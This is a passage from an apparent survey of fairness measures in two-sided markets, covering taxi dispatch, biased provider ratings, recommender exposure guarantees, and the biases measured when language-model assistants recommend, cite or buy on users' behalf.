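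When demand was low, the Gini coefficient of weekly income was 0.18 with five taxis per square kilometre, 0.32 with 15 and 0.45 with 25. When passengers wanted 60% of the distance that the taxis could drive, it was only 0.01 at all three densities. Bokányi and Hannák explain in *Understanding Inequalities in Ride-Hailing Services Through Simulations* (2020), the published version of the study, that extra taxis increase inequality because a driver on the outskirts gets a job only if nobody is closer, which is less likely when there are more taxis. The Gini also depended on traffic patterns, and was as high as 0.76 at low demand when most trips led towards the centre.

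Bokányi and Hannák then changed the rule to give each job to the driver within 1 km who had earned the least so far. Incomes became more equal in every city layout they tried. Average income also rose in layouts where most trips led out of the centre, because drivers who had been stranded at the edge of the city under the old rule now got work.

The 1 km limit effectively guarantees passengers a minimum level of service, since it keeps the car's drive to them under about two minutes. Bokányi and Hannák acknowledge that the limit is arbitrary and directly affects how much the rule reduces total income. They also acknowledge that in their model the differences between drivers would even out over a long enough period, but they argue for measuring a single week because drivers have weekly bills.

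### Income per month or income per hour

Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019), in *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, tested similar rules on a month of records from a taxi company in a large Asian city, with 1,462 drivers and about 231,000 jobs. The company sent the nearest taxi to each job. The lower-earning half of the drivers received 28% of all income, and the top fifth received 40%.

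Drivers in these records worked different hours, so Sühr and colleagues had to choose whether to compare total or hourly income. If one driver works 20 hours and another works 40, paying each $400 makes their totals equal but gives the first $20 an hour and the second $10. They argue for equal income per hour of active time, judged over weeks instead of trip by trip, so that drivers can make up for a bad day later.

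The researchers measured a driver's income as the length of each paid trip minus the distance driven to the pick-up, and a passenger's cost as the distance the taxi had to come. The inequality scores below belong to the same family as the Theil index, and a score of 0 means equality. The percentages are changes relative to the nearest-driver rule.

| Who gets the job | Inequality of monthly income | Inequality of hourly income | Drivers' total income | Distance to passengers |
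|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest driver | 0.137 | 0.083 | – | – |
| Driver with the lowest total income | 0.001 | 0.066 | −41% | +190% |
| Driver with the lowest hourly income | 0.042 | 0.003 | −42% | +194% |
| Equal weights on hourly income and passengers' distance | 0.133 | 0.083 | +1% | −4% |

Sending the driver with the lowest total income made monthly incomes almost perfectly equal but removed only a fifth of the inequality in hourly income, because the longer drivers worked, the less they earned per hour. Sending the driver with the lowest hourly income instead fixed this problem.

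Both rules were much worse for passengers. The median distance to the car rose from 1.0 km to 3.9 km, since the lowest-paid driver could be on the other side of the city. Drivers also lost out because they spent more time driving unpaid. Yet inequality among passengers fell by almost 60%. Reporting only inequality, even for both sides, would have made the system look much better although it served both drivers and passengers much worse.

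The weighted rule avoided these losses but reduced hourly inequality by less than 1%. Its small gains for passengers may not carry over to another city, because Sühr and colleagues attribute a similar gain under another weighted rule to where drivers happened to be when later requests came in.

Putting all the weight on hourly income made it more unequal, raising its inequality score from 0.083 to 0.453. The formula compared every driver with the highest hourly income so far. Once a driver with a very high hourly income went offline, nobody could catch up, and the easiest way to reduce the gap was to give jobs to drivers who had worked few hours. A fairness target in the formula doesn't guarantee a fair result, so the platform has to measure what drivers actually earn.

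Later work also considered differences between groups of drivers. *Subgroup fairness in two-sided markets* (Zhou, Mareček and Shorten, 2021) gives separate weights to inequality within groups, inequality between groups and passengers' waiting times, because equalising pay among drivers of the same sex can still leave a pay gap between the sexes.

Fairness over time doesn't always require worse matches. Plaut (2020) proved in *Almost Envy-free Repeated Matching in Two-sided Markets* that a platform can choose the most valuable set of matches at every stage and keep the cumulative result fair, meaning that removing a single match would end any participant's envy of another. The proof requires both sides to value a match equally and allows only two possible values, so it doesn't cover taxis at many different distances.

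### When the ratings are biased

In the taxi data, a fairer rule usually meant a worse match for someone. This conflict can be much smaller if the platform's information about providers is wrong. In *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, Smit and Santos (2026) model a service platform with 40 providers, half of whom belong to a marginalised group. Each transaction has four steps.

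1. The platform shows the buyer a list of *k* providers. At least *k*_G of them have a Good rating, and at least *k*_M of those are marginalised. It fills any other places at random.
2. The buyer picks one. A provider with a Good rating has a weight of 1 and a provider with a Bad rating has a weight of 1 − *γ*, where *γ* is how sensitive buyers are to ratings. The buyer doesn't see which group a provider belongs to.
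3. The provider makes either a high or a low effort. Either way the job pays 1.2, but a high effort costs the provider 1.
4. The buyer's report replaces the provider's old rating. Low effort always leads to a Bad rating. High effort leads to a Good one, except that buyers wrongly report a marginalised provider's high effort as low with probability *ε*, the rating bias.

Providers then tend to copy members of their own group who earn more. Smit and Santos compute how the market behaves in the long run and score it on two measures. User experience is the share of providers who put in high effort. The parity ratio is the average earnings of the worse-off group, net of effort, divided by those of the better-off group, so 1 means equality.

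A provider nets 0.2 per job with high effort and 1.2 with low effort, so high effort is worthwhile only if a Good rating makes the provider more than six times as likely to be chosen. At a rating sensitivity of 0.8, buyers are only five times as likely to choose a provider rated Good over one rated Bad, so the platform has to supply the rest of the incentive by showing more providers with Good ratings. Marginalised providers need a stronger incentive because their effort sometimes goes unrewarded. With a bias of 0.3, a Good rating has to make them about eight times as likely to be chosen. In one simulation with that bias and lists of ten, reserving five places for providers with Good ratings induced high effort mainly in the dominant group, while reserving all ten induced it in both groups.

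Showing more providers with Good ratings therefore helps buyers. But once both groups make a high effort, it lowers parity, because marginalised providers have fewer Good ratings than they deserve. If everyone makes a high effort and the bias is 0.5, only half of marginalised providers have a Good rating at any time. On a list with only Good ratings, the marginalised group earns half as much as the dominant group. On a random list, it would earn about 60% as much, since buyers sometimes choose a provider with a Bad rating. A platform that ignores group membership therefore has to trade off the benefit to buyers against parity.

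Reserving places for marginalised providers with Good ratings removes most of this conflict. Buyers see just as many Good ratings as before, and the providers in the reserved places work as hard as those they replace. In the simulations with lists of 20, changing the number of reserved places greatly affected parity but barely affected user experience. At a rating sensitivity of 0.8, raising the bias from 0.15 to 0.5 increased the best number of reserved places from 3 to 9.

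A rough calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose all 40 providers make a high effort and the list of 20 includes only providers rated Good. With a bias of 0.15, 17 marginalised and 20 dominant providers qualify. Reserving three places for marginalised providers leaves 17 places for the other 14 and the 20 dominant providers. The marginalised providers get seven of these on average, which gives each group ten places in total. With a bias of 0.5, only ten marginalised providers qualify, and reserving nine places for them gives the group about 9.5 in total.

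The same calculation shows the danger of misjudging the bias. If the platform reserves three places when the bias is really 0.5, the parity ratio rises only from 0.50 to 0.59. If it reserves nine when the bias is really 0.15, the dominant group becomes the worse-off one and the ratio falls from 0.85 to 0.65, which is worse than reserving none. In the full model, reserving far too many places can also harm buyers, because dominant providers benefit so little from a Good rating that they stop making an effort.

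Smit and Santos are more optimistic about uncertainty. They set the true bias at 0.35 and assumed that the platform knew only a range around it. Even with a range 0.7 wide, choosing the settings with the best worst case gave higher parity than reserving no places. Choosing those with the best average gave almost the same results until the range was wider than about 0.5. But their ranges are centred on the true value, so the test doesn't cover a platform that is confident in a wrong estimate. They also give two different list lengths and rating sensitivities for this test, so the pattern is more useful than the exact figures.

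The model also redraws ratings constantly, so an undeserved Bad rating soon disappears. On a real site, such a rating could keep a provider off the list for months, and the reserved places would go to other members of the group. The parity ratio wouldn't show this, because it compares only group averages.

### What provider fairness costs buyers

Seputis and colleagues found less encouraging results when they guaranteed every producer exposure. They tested the guarantee on film ratings from 943 people for 1,680 films, Amazon reviews covering 10,000 consumers and 10,000 products, and an artificial market with 1,000 of each. When each consumer got one recommendation, the guarantee barely hurt consumers. With ten recommendations, the strictest guarantee lowered average relevance by 15–25%. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the loss at 10–30% for lists of five or ten.

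They were testing a result from *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024), which studies platforms that recommend one item to each user. The paper proves that, with two groups of users who have opposite tastes, fairness to items harms users least when the groups are the same size. For example, if half of all readers love one book and half love another, recommending each reader's favourite is also fair to both books. But if everyone loves the same book, recommending the other disappoints whoever receives it.

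They also built a recommender for computer-science preprints and tested it on samples of 200 papers and 500 readers. When the recommender guaranteed each paper up to about 90% of the best achievable minimum, the worst-served reader lost little on average, but the loss rose steeply above that level. The loss was larger among readers with similar interests.

The two studies agree about single recommendations, and they differ on longer lists mainly because of how varied buyers' tastes are beyond their first choice. Suppose six buyers each have a different favourite among six sellers, worth 1 to them. The five buyers who prefer another seller value seller 6 at 0.8, and all other matches are worth 0.2. With one recommendation each, every buyer gets their favourite and every seller appears once. With two each, the best lists for buyers also show seller 6 to those five buyers, for a total value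 of 10.2. If every seller has to appear exactly twice, the total falls to 7.8, a loss of 24%. If the buyers' second choices had been as varied as their first, equal exposure would not have lowered the total.

Part of the contrast may also come from short recommendation lists, which limit how high a guarantee can be. In the full film data, one recommendation for each of the 943 users can't cover all 1,680 films, so the highest possible guarantee is zero, which requires no change to the recommendations. With ten recommendations per user, every film can appear at least five times. The Amazon data don't have this problem, because 10,000 recommendations can cover 10,000 products once each.

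Seputis and colleagues also leave out position bias. On a real list, placing the less relevant items lower would harm consumers less, but it would also give the producers of those items less actual exposure.

Smit and Santos found that buyers lost almost nothing, even with lists of 20, because their marginalised providers are just as good as the others and only have worse ratings. Reserving places for these providers corrects for the inaccurate ratings. Seputis and colleagues treat their relevance scores as correct, so moving exposure away from the highest-scoring items always counts as a loss. If the scores were biased against some producers, the true loss would be smaller. Which result applies to a real platform therefore depends largely on whether its low-ranked providers are worse matches or only look worse in the data.

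Errors in estimating buyers' tastes matter as well. With no data on a new user, a platform may assume average tastes. Suppose half of its users value three items at 10, 2 and 1, and the other half value them at 1, 2 and 10, so the averages are 5.5, 2 and 5.5. A new user shown the middle item would seem to lose 64% of the best match's value, compared with 80% for everyone else. An algorithm that has to show the item to someone will therefore tend to choose new users, even though they have the same tastes as the others and actually lose 80%. Greenwood and colleagues proved that fairness to items can in theory make the harm from such errors arbitrarily worse. In their preprint data, it didn't make the harm worse on average, because readers with unknown tastes already got poor recommendations.

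Fairness to providers can also help buyers when stock is limited. In simulations by Seputis and colleagues, moderate guarantees often raised the fraction of goods sold, because the most popular items sold out more slowly. The guarantees also raised the total value of sales, but this is weaker evidence because the simulation assigned higher prices to less popular products.

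## Markets in which AI systems recommend or buy

In the markets described so far, people usually made the final choice, even when software ranked the sellers. A buyer can now ask an assistant built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, to draw up a shortlist or even make the purchase. The three fairness measures still apply, but many buyers' choices may now depend on the same model. Researchers can also rerun a model's choice with a single feature changed.

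### One model, many buyers

In Market A, sellers 5 and 6 are equally appealing, and each has 25% of sales. If a more attractive name raised seller 6's weight by 5%, its share would rise to 25.9%. If every buyer instead used the same assistant, and it always picked the seller with the highest weight, the same 5% advantage would give seller 6 every sale, and the Gini coefficient would be 0.833. Real assistants vary their answers and consider what each user wants, so they will usually concentrate sales less than this. But a quirk in a widely used model shifts all its users' choices in the same direction, while the quirks of buyers who choose for themselves partly cancel out.

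The same uniformity makes a model's choices easier to study. A language model can start each request with no memory of the last one, so researchers can have it judge the same listing afresh with a different photo. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in a seller's chance of being chosen takes roughly 1,600 runs of each version, which a program can do unattended. People can't forget a listing on request, and the Kiva researchers had to recruit more than 400 participants for each of their experiments.

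The analyst can use the measured effect to compute a benchmark that removes it, but the benchmark applies only to the model version and kinds of listings tested.

### The Music Lab with language models

In October 2026, Hashemi and colleagues reported a version of the Music Lab experiment in which language models replaced the human listeners. They simulated 168,480 listeners in total, with a separate population for each of 13 models. Each listener had an age, gender, country and taste in music. The 48 songs were new, so the models couldn't have learned from their training data which ones were popular.

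Each listener saw all 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 listeners saw nothing about other listeners' choices. In another eight worlds of 720 listeners, listeners saw how often earlier listeners had recommended each song (weak influence). In eight more, they also saw the songs sorted by that number (strong influence). The table shows the average Gini coefficients. "Reasoning" models work through a problem before they answer.

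| Models | No influence | Weak influence | Strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.446 | 0.706 | 0.794 |
| Five reasoning models | 0.528 | 0.657 | 0.722 |
| Eight other models | 0.395 | 0.737 | 0.838 |

Even without social influence, the average Gini coefficient is more than twice the 0.187 found among human listeners. Chance explains little of this, because 48 equally good songs would have a Gini of about 0.15 if each listener recommended only one song, and more recommendations would lower it. Listeners that ran on the same model evidently had similar tastes, despite their different ages and favourite genres.

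Hashemi and colleagues note that two worlds can be equally unequal while favouring entirely different songs. The Gini coefficient doesn't measure this difference. For example, showing the counts to listeners in the OpenAI GPT-5 nano test didn't raise the Gini coefficient, but it significantly changed which songs they recommended.

Under strong influence, a song's share of recommendations differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between two worlds of the same model. This is a large difference, because the average song had only 2.1% of recommendations. By the distance formula used for no-effect benchmarks, about 57% of recommendations would have to move to a different song to make one world match another, compared with about 7% for random halves of the group without influence.

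Early choices explain much of this. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The first 30 listeners' recommendations had a correlation of 0.998 with later ones under strong influence. The correlation between songs' shares with and without influence was only 0.118. Unlike the human listeners, the language models did not consistently drift back towards the independent group's ranking.

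Letting the simulated listeners read 12 songs instead of four slightly reduced the distance between worlds, from 57% to 48%. More capable models also followed the crowd less, and Hashemi and colleagues expect herding on such simple tasks to decline as models improve. The comparison with people is only rough, since people heard the songs and chose which to download. Each simulated population used a single model, while buyers in a real market would probably use several.

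### When the first offer wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, invented customers looking for Mexican food or a contractor, and businesses that could serve them.

1. The customer's assistant searches for businesses.
2. It writes to some of them to ask about prices and features, such as parking.
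3. The businesses' agents reply and make proposals.
4. The assistant accepts a proposal and pays.

An order is worth twice the average price of the requested items if it meets every requirement, and nothing otherwise. The customer's gain is that value minus the price paid. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and smaller models that anyone can download. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

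When the search returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. But businesses that sent proposals sooner were much more likely to make the sale. In October 2025, Bansal and colleagues reported that assistants accepted the first proposal 60–100% of the time and almost never the third, a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the first. The advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. These percentages match 9 and 2 choices out of 15, so the sample may be small.

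The order of the search results had much less effect on the stronger models, which chose about equally among three identical businesses wherever they appeared in the list. A business that replied late, however, was almost never chosen. The usual exposure weights would be misleading here because they assume that buyers look mostly at the top.

A benchmark can remove the effect of the order in which proposals arrive. Under this benchmark, three identical businesses should each get a third of the sales. An assistant that always accepts the first proposal gives the first business a share 66.7 percentage points above that. If the assistant accepts the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, the first business's share is 26.7 points above the benchmark.

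When sellers differ, the analyst needs a choice model. Suppose that replying first multiplies a seller's weight by ten, and seller 1 in Market A always replies first. Seller 1's share is then 10/21, or 47.6%. Setting the multiplier to 1 gives the benchmark, in which seller 1 has 8.3%. The distance between the two markets is 39.3 points.

As with the lottery for smiles, randomly choosing who goes first doesn't remove the effect. If each of the six sellers went first equally often, sellers 1 and 2 would each average 10.7% of sales, compared with 8.3% in the benchmark, and sellers 5 and 6 would each average 22.2%, compared with 25%. A platform could instead hold all proposals until a deadline, show them to the assistant together, and rerun some choices in a different order to check that order no longer matters.

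Speed can be a good reason to choose a business, as when someone with a burst pipe hires the first plumber who replies. But customers in the simulation lost nothing by waiting, so favouring offers just because they came early couldn't help them.

The choice of which businesses to count matters here too, because most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses in their search results, and a business that nobody contacts can't make a proposal. A fairness measure that covers only the businesses that made proposals would leave out most of the market. Longer lists of search results didn't solve the problem. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total gain in the larger restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists lead assistants to talk to more unsuitable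 businesses and then accept a poor early offer.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for newer ones. The figures still show that an assistant can serve its customers well while giving most sales to whichever seller replies first.

### Equal gains or larger ones

When AI agents trade for themselves, the most equal market isn't always the most productive. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated 18 traders, all run by the model DeepSeek-V3. Each trader could produce one of three goods and needed the other two. Any trader could cheat by taking goods without delivering its own. As the simulation went on, they added up to 16 programs that always cheated.

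Ng and Shen ran one version of their market with an automatic regulator that fined and suspended cheats. The Gini coefficient of honest traders' gains was 0.068, and the average gain over 200 rounds was 1,288. In another version, traders could ask a neutral mediator to complete an exchange, and the Gini was 0.221 and the average gain 1,556. Multiplying each average by 1 − *G* gives the welfare measure that corresponds to the Gini, which was 1,200 with the regulator and 1,212 with the mediator. The choice between them depends on how much weight one gives to equality. Each version was run only once, so the small difference in welfare is little evidence that either is better.

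### Competition between AI providers

The companies that supply AI systems also compete for users, and their market shares affect the sellers. Suppose sellers 5 and 6 are equally appealing, but 60% of buyers use an assistant that always picks seller 5 and 40% use one that always picks seller 6. The sellers' market shares are then 60% and 40%. If buyers switched assistants, sales would move from one seller to the other even if neither seller changed its offer.

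Kim and colleagues compared each AI provider's share of requests with a merit-based target, and they also suggest an equal share as a possible target. With the seven systems in their simulation, an equal share is 14.3%. Qwen3 received 57.8% of requests when it was available from the start, 43.5 percentage points above an equal share. For a merit-based target, the analyst can measure merit with a benchmark test, as they did, or by how useful the answers proved in the market itself. Measuring merit in the market can favour providers that happen to receive easier questions.

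One of their measures, the gap between the largest provider's share and its target, can miss a larger gap for another provider. When Qwen3 joined halfway through, it ended up 7.1 points above its merit-based target, but the second-largest provider, Kimi K2.5, was 9.0 points above its own. Reporting the gap for every provider is safer.

Kim and colleagues also suggest measuring retention, the fraction of a user's next requests that go to a provider after the user first tries it. A specialist system might have a small market share but keep nearly all the users it suits, which would be a reason not to treat its small share as a sign of unfairness.

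Real users, unlike the simulated ones, also care about price and speed, and many use whatever system their employer or phone provides. Kim and colleagues propose checking such simulations by comparing the simulated ranking of systems with real download counts or market shares.

### Which websites does AI search cite?

For *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) put 32 questions in German to four live systems: ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity. They used servers in Switzerland and repeated the questions daily, with some gaps, from 24 January to 20 March 2026. The questions covered telecommunications, property sales, sporting goods and consumer electronics. Schulte is affiliated with Aurora Intelligence, which supplied the daily data.

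Researchers counted how often each AI system cited each website. The Gini coefficient averaged 0.715 and ranged from 0.671 for Perplexity to 0.782 for Google AI Mode. These figures measure inequality in exposure, since a citation doesn't necessarily lead to a visit or a sale.

The formula uses the number of citations per website, and Schulte and colleagues don't mention any websites with zero citations, so they appear to have included only websites that a system cited at least once. If only one in ten relevant websites was ever cited, the Gini coefficient for all relevant websites would be 0.97.

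This choice of pool can also distort comparisons between systems. Suppose one system cites five websites 20 times each, while another does the same but also cites 20 smaller websites once each. If each system's pool includes only the websites it cited, the first has a Gini of 0 and the second 0.633, even though the second cites more websites. If both pools include all 25 websites, the first system's Gini is 0.8 and the second's is still 0.633. The higher figure for Google AI Mode could therefore mean that it favours a few websites more strongly, or that it cites a longer list of minor ones.

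Answers to the same question also vary widely. When Schulte and colleagues repeated a question within 24 hours, only 32–43% of the websites cited in either of two answers appeared in both, depending on the topic. A website missing from one answer may appear in the next, so inequality measured from a single answer will usually be higher than inequality measured over several weeks. Schulte and colleagues recommend running each question at least eight times to measure which websites a system cites, and at least seven times to measure how often it mentions a brand.

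In the repeated runs, ChatGPT gave no citations 57.8% of the time. A Gini coefficient calculated from citations can't include these answers, even though they might replace visits that websites would have received from an ordinary search.

### Changing only the advertiser's name

In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (October 2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues tested how an advertiser's name affects GPT-4o's rating of how well an advertisement matches a search. They took 2,000 pairs of real searches and retail advertisements from Microsoft, using only searches that didn't mention a company. They replaced the advertiser's name in each pair with each of six retailers' names in turn, and had GPT-4o rate every version.

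GPT-4o rated 14.6% of advertisements as bad when they carried the name of Retailer A, a large, well-known company, compared with 15.1–16.6% for the other five names. In a similar test with 878 job advertisements, the better-known of two job sites got 14.4% bad ratings and the other got 15.3%. Fame didn't fully explain the results, because Retailer B did slightly better than Retailer A when the researchers counted "fair" ratings as well as bad ones.

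Wang and colleagues repeated every rating ten times and found that Retailer A's advantage over the average of the other five retailers was statistically significant. This shows that the advantage isn't just random variation in GPT-4o's answers. It is weaker evidence that the advantage would hold for other advertisements, because all ten repetitions used the same 2,000.

They also tested a smaller model, Qwen-7B, which they had trained on 700,000 rated examples to judge advertisements. Retailer A's average score was about 1.5 points above the average of the other five. The lead was still 1.4 points after they removed a random half of Retailer A's training examples, but it disappeared when they instead removed half of the examples rated good or fair and kept the rest. This suggests that the model had learned to associate the retailer's name with good ratings.

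Hiding the company's name is a simple way to remove its effect, but the name sometimes matters to the buyer. When the search didn't mention a company, Qwen-7B distinguished relevant advertisements from irrelevant ones just as well without the name as with it. When the search did mention one, hiding the name lowered the model's score from 0.804 to 0.766, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A platform could therefore hide names only for searches that don't ask for a particular company.

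These tests measured ratings, not sales. A small difference in ratings might not affect sales if a platform shows every advertisement rated above a low threshold, but it could decide every sale if the platform shows only the highest-rated of several similar advertisements.

### What an outside auditor would need

A simulation can show that a model has a tendency, but an auditor needs records from the real market to measure how much harm that tendency causes.

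| What the auditor wants to measure | Records or access needed |
|---|---|
| Gini coefficient or bottom-group share | All available providers and their sales, including providers that no assistant found or contacted |
| Effect of list position or arrival order | Each shortlist and proposal, with its position or time, and the final choice |
| Effect of a name, photo or other feature | A way to rerun real requests on the same model version with that feature changed |
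| Effect on the whole market | How common each kind of request is, which model handles it, and how ratings lead to purchases |
| AI providers' market shares | The number of requests each provider handles over the same period |

Outsiders can do some of this without help, by putting the same question to an assistant many times or testing it on invented listings. But they can't tell whether their questions resemble the ones people ask. Schulte and colleagues point out that AI search companies offer no equivalent of Google Search Console, a tool that shows website owners which searches lead to their pages. An outside researcher may therefore give a rare question the same weight as a common one.

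Published results from inside a company may also leave out what an auditor needs. To protect confidential information, Wang and colleagues hid the advertisers' names and added undisclosed constants to their figures. Readers can still see that the two job sites' rates of bad ratings differed by 0.9 percentage points, but not how large that difference is relative to the rates. If the true rates were 14.4% and 15.3%, the second site's rate would be 6% higher than the first's, but if they were 2.7% and 3.6%, it would be a third higher.

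An auditor may not need to read customers' private conversations. The company could run the auditor's tests on its own servers and return only totals, if the auditor chose the sample and could verify which model produced the results. The company would also have to keep old versions of the model available, because otherwise the auditor could mistake the effect of an update for the effect of a changed feature.

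Rerunning old requests can't show how sellers will react. If businesses learn that assistants accept the first offer, they may spend more on replying quickly and less on their products. Detecting that would take records of response times, prices and quality over many months.
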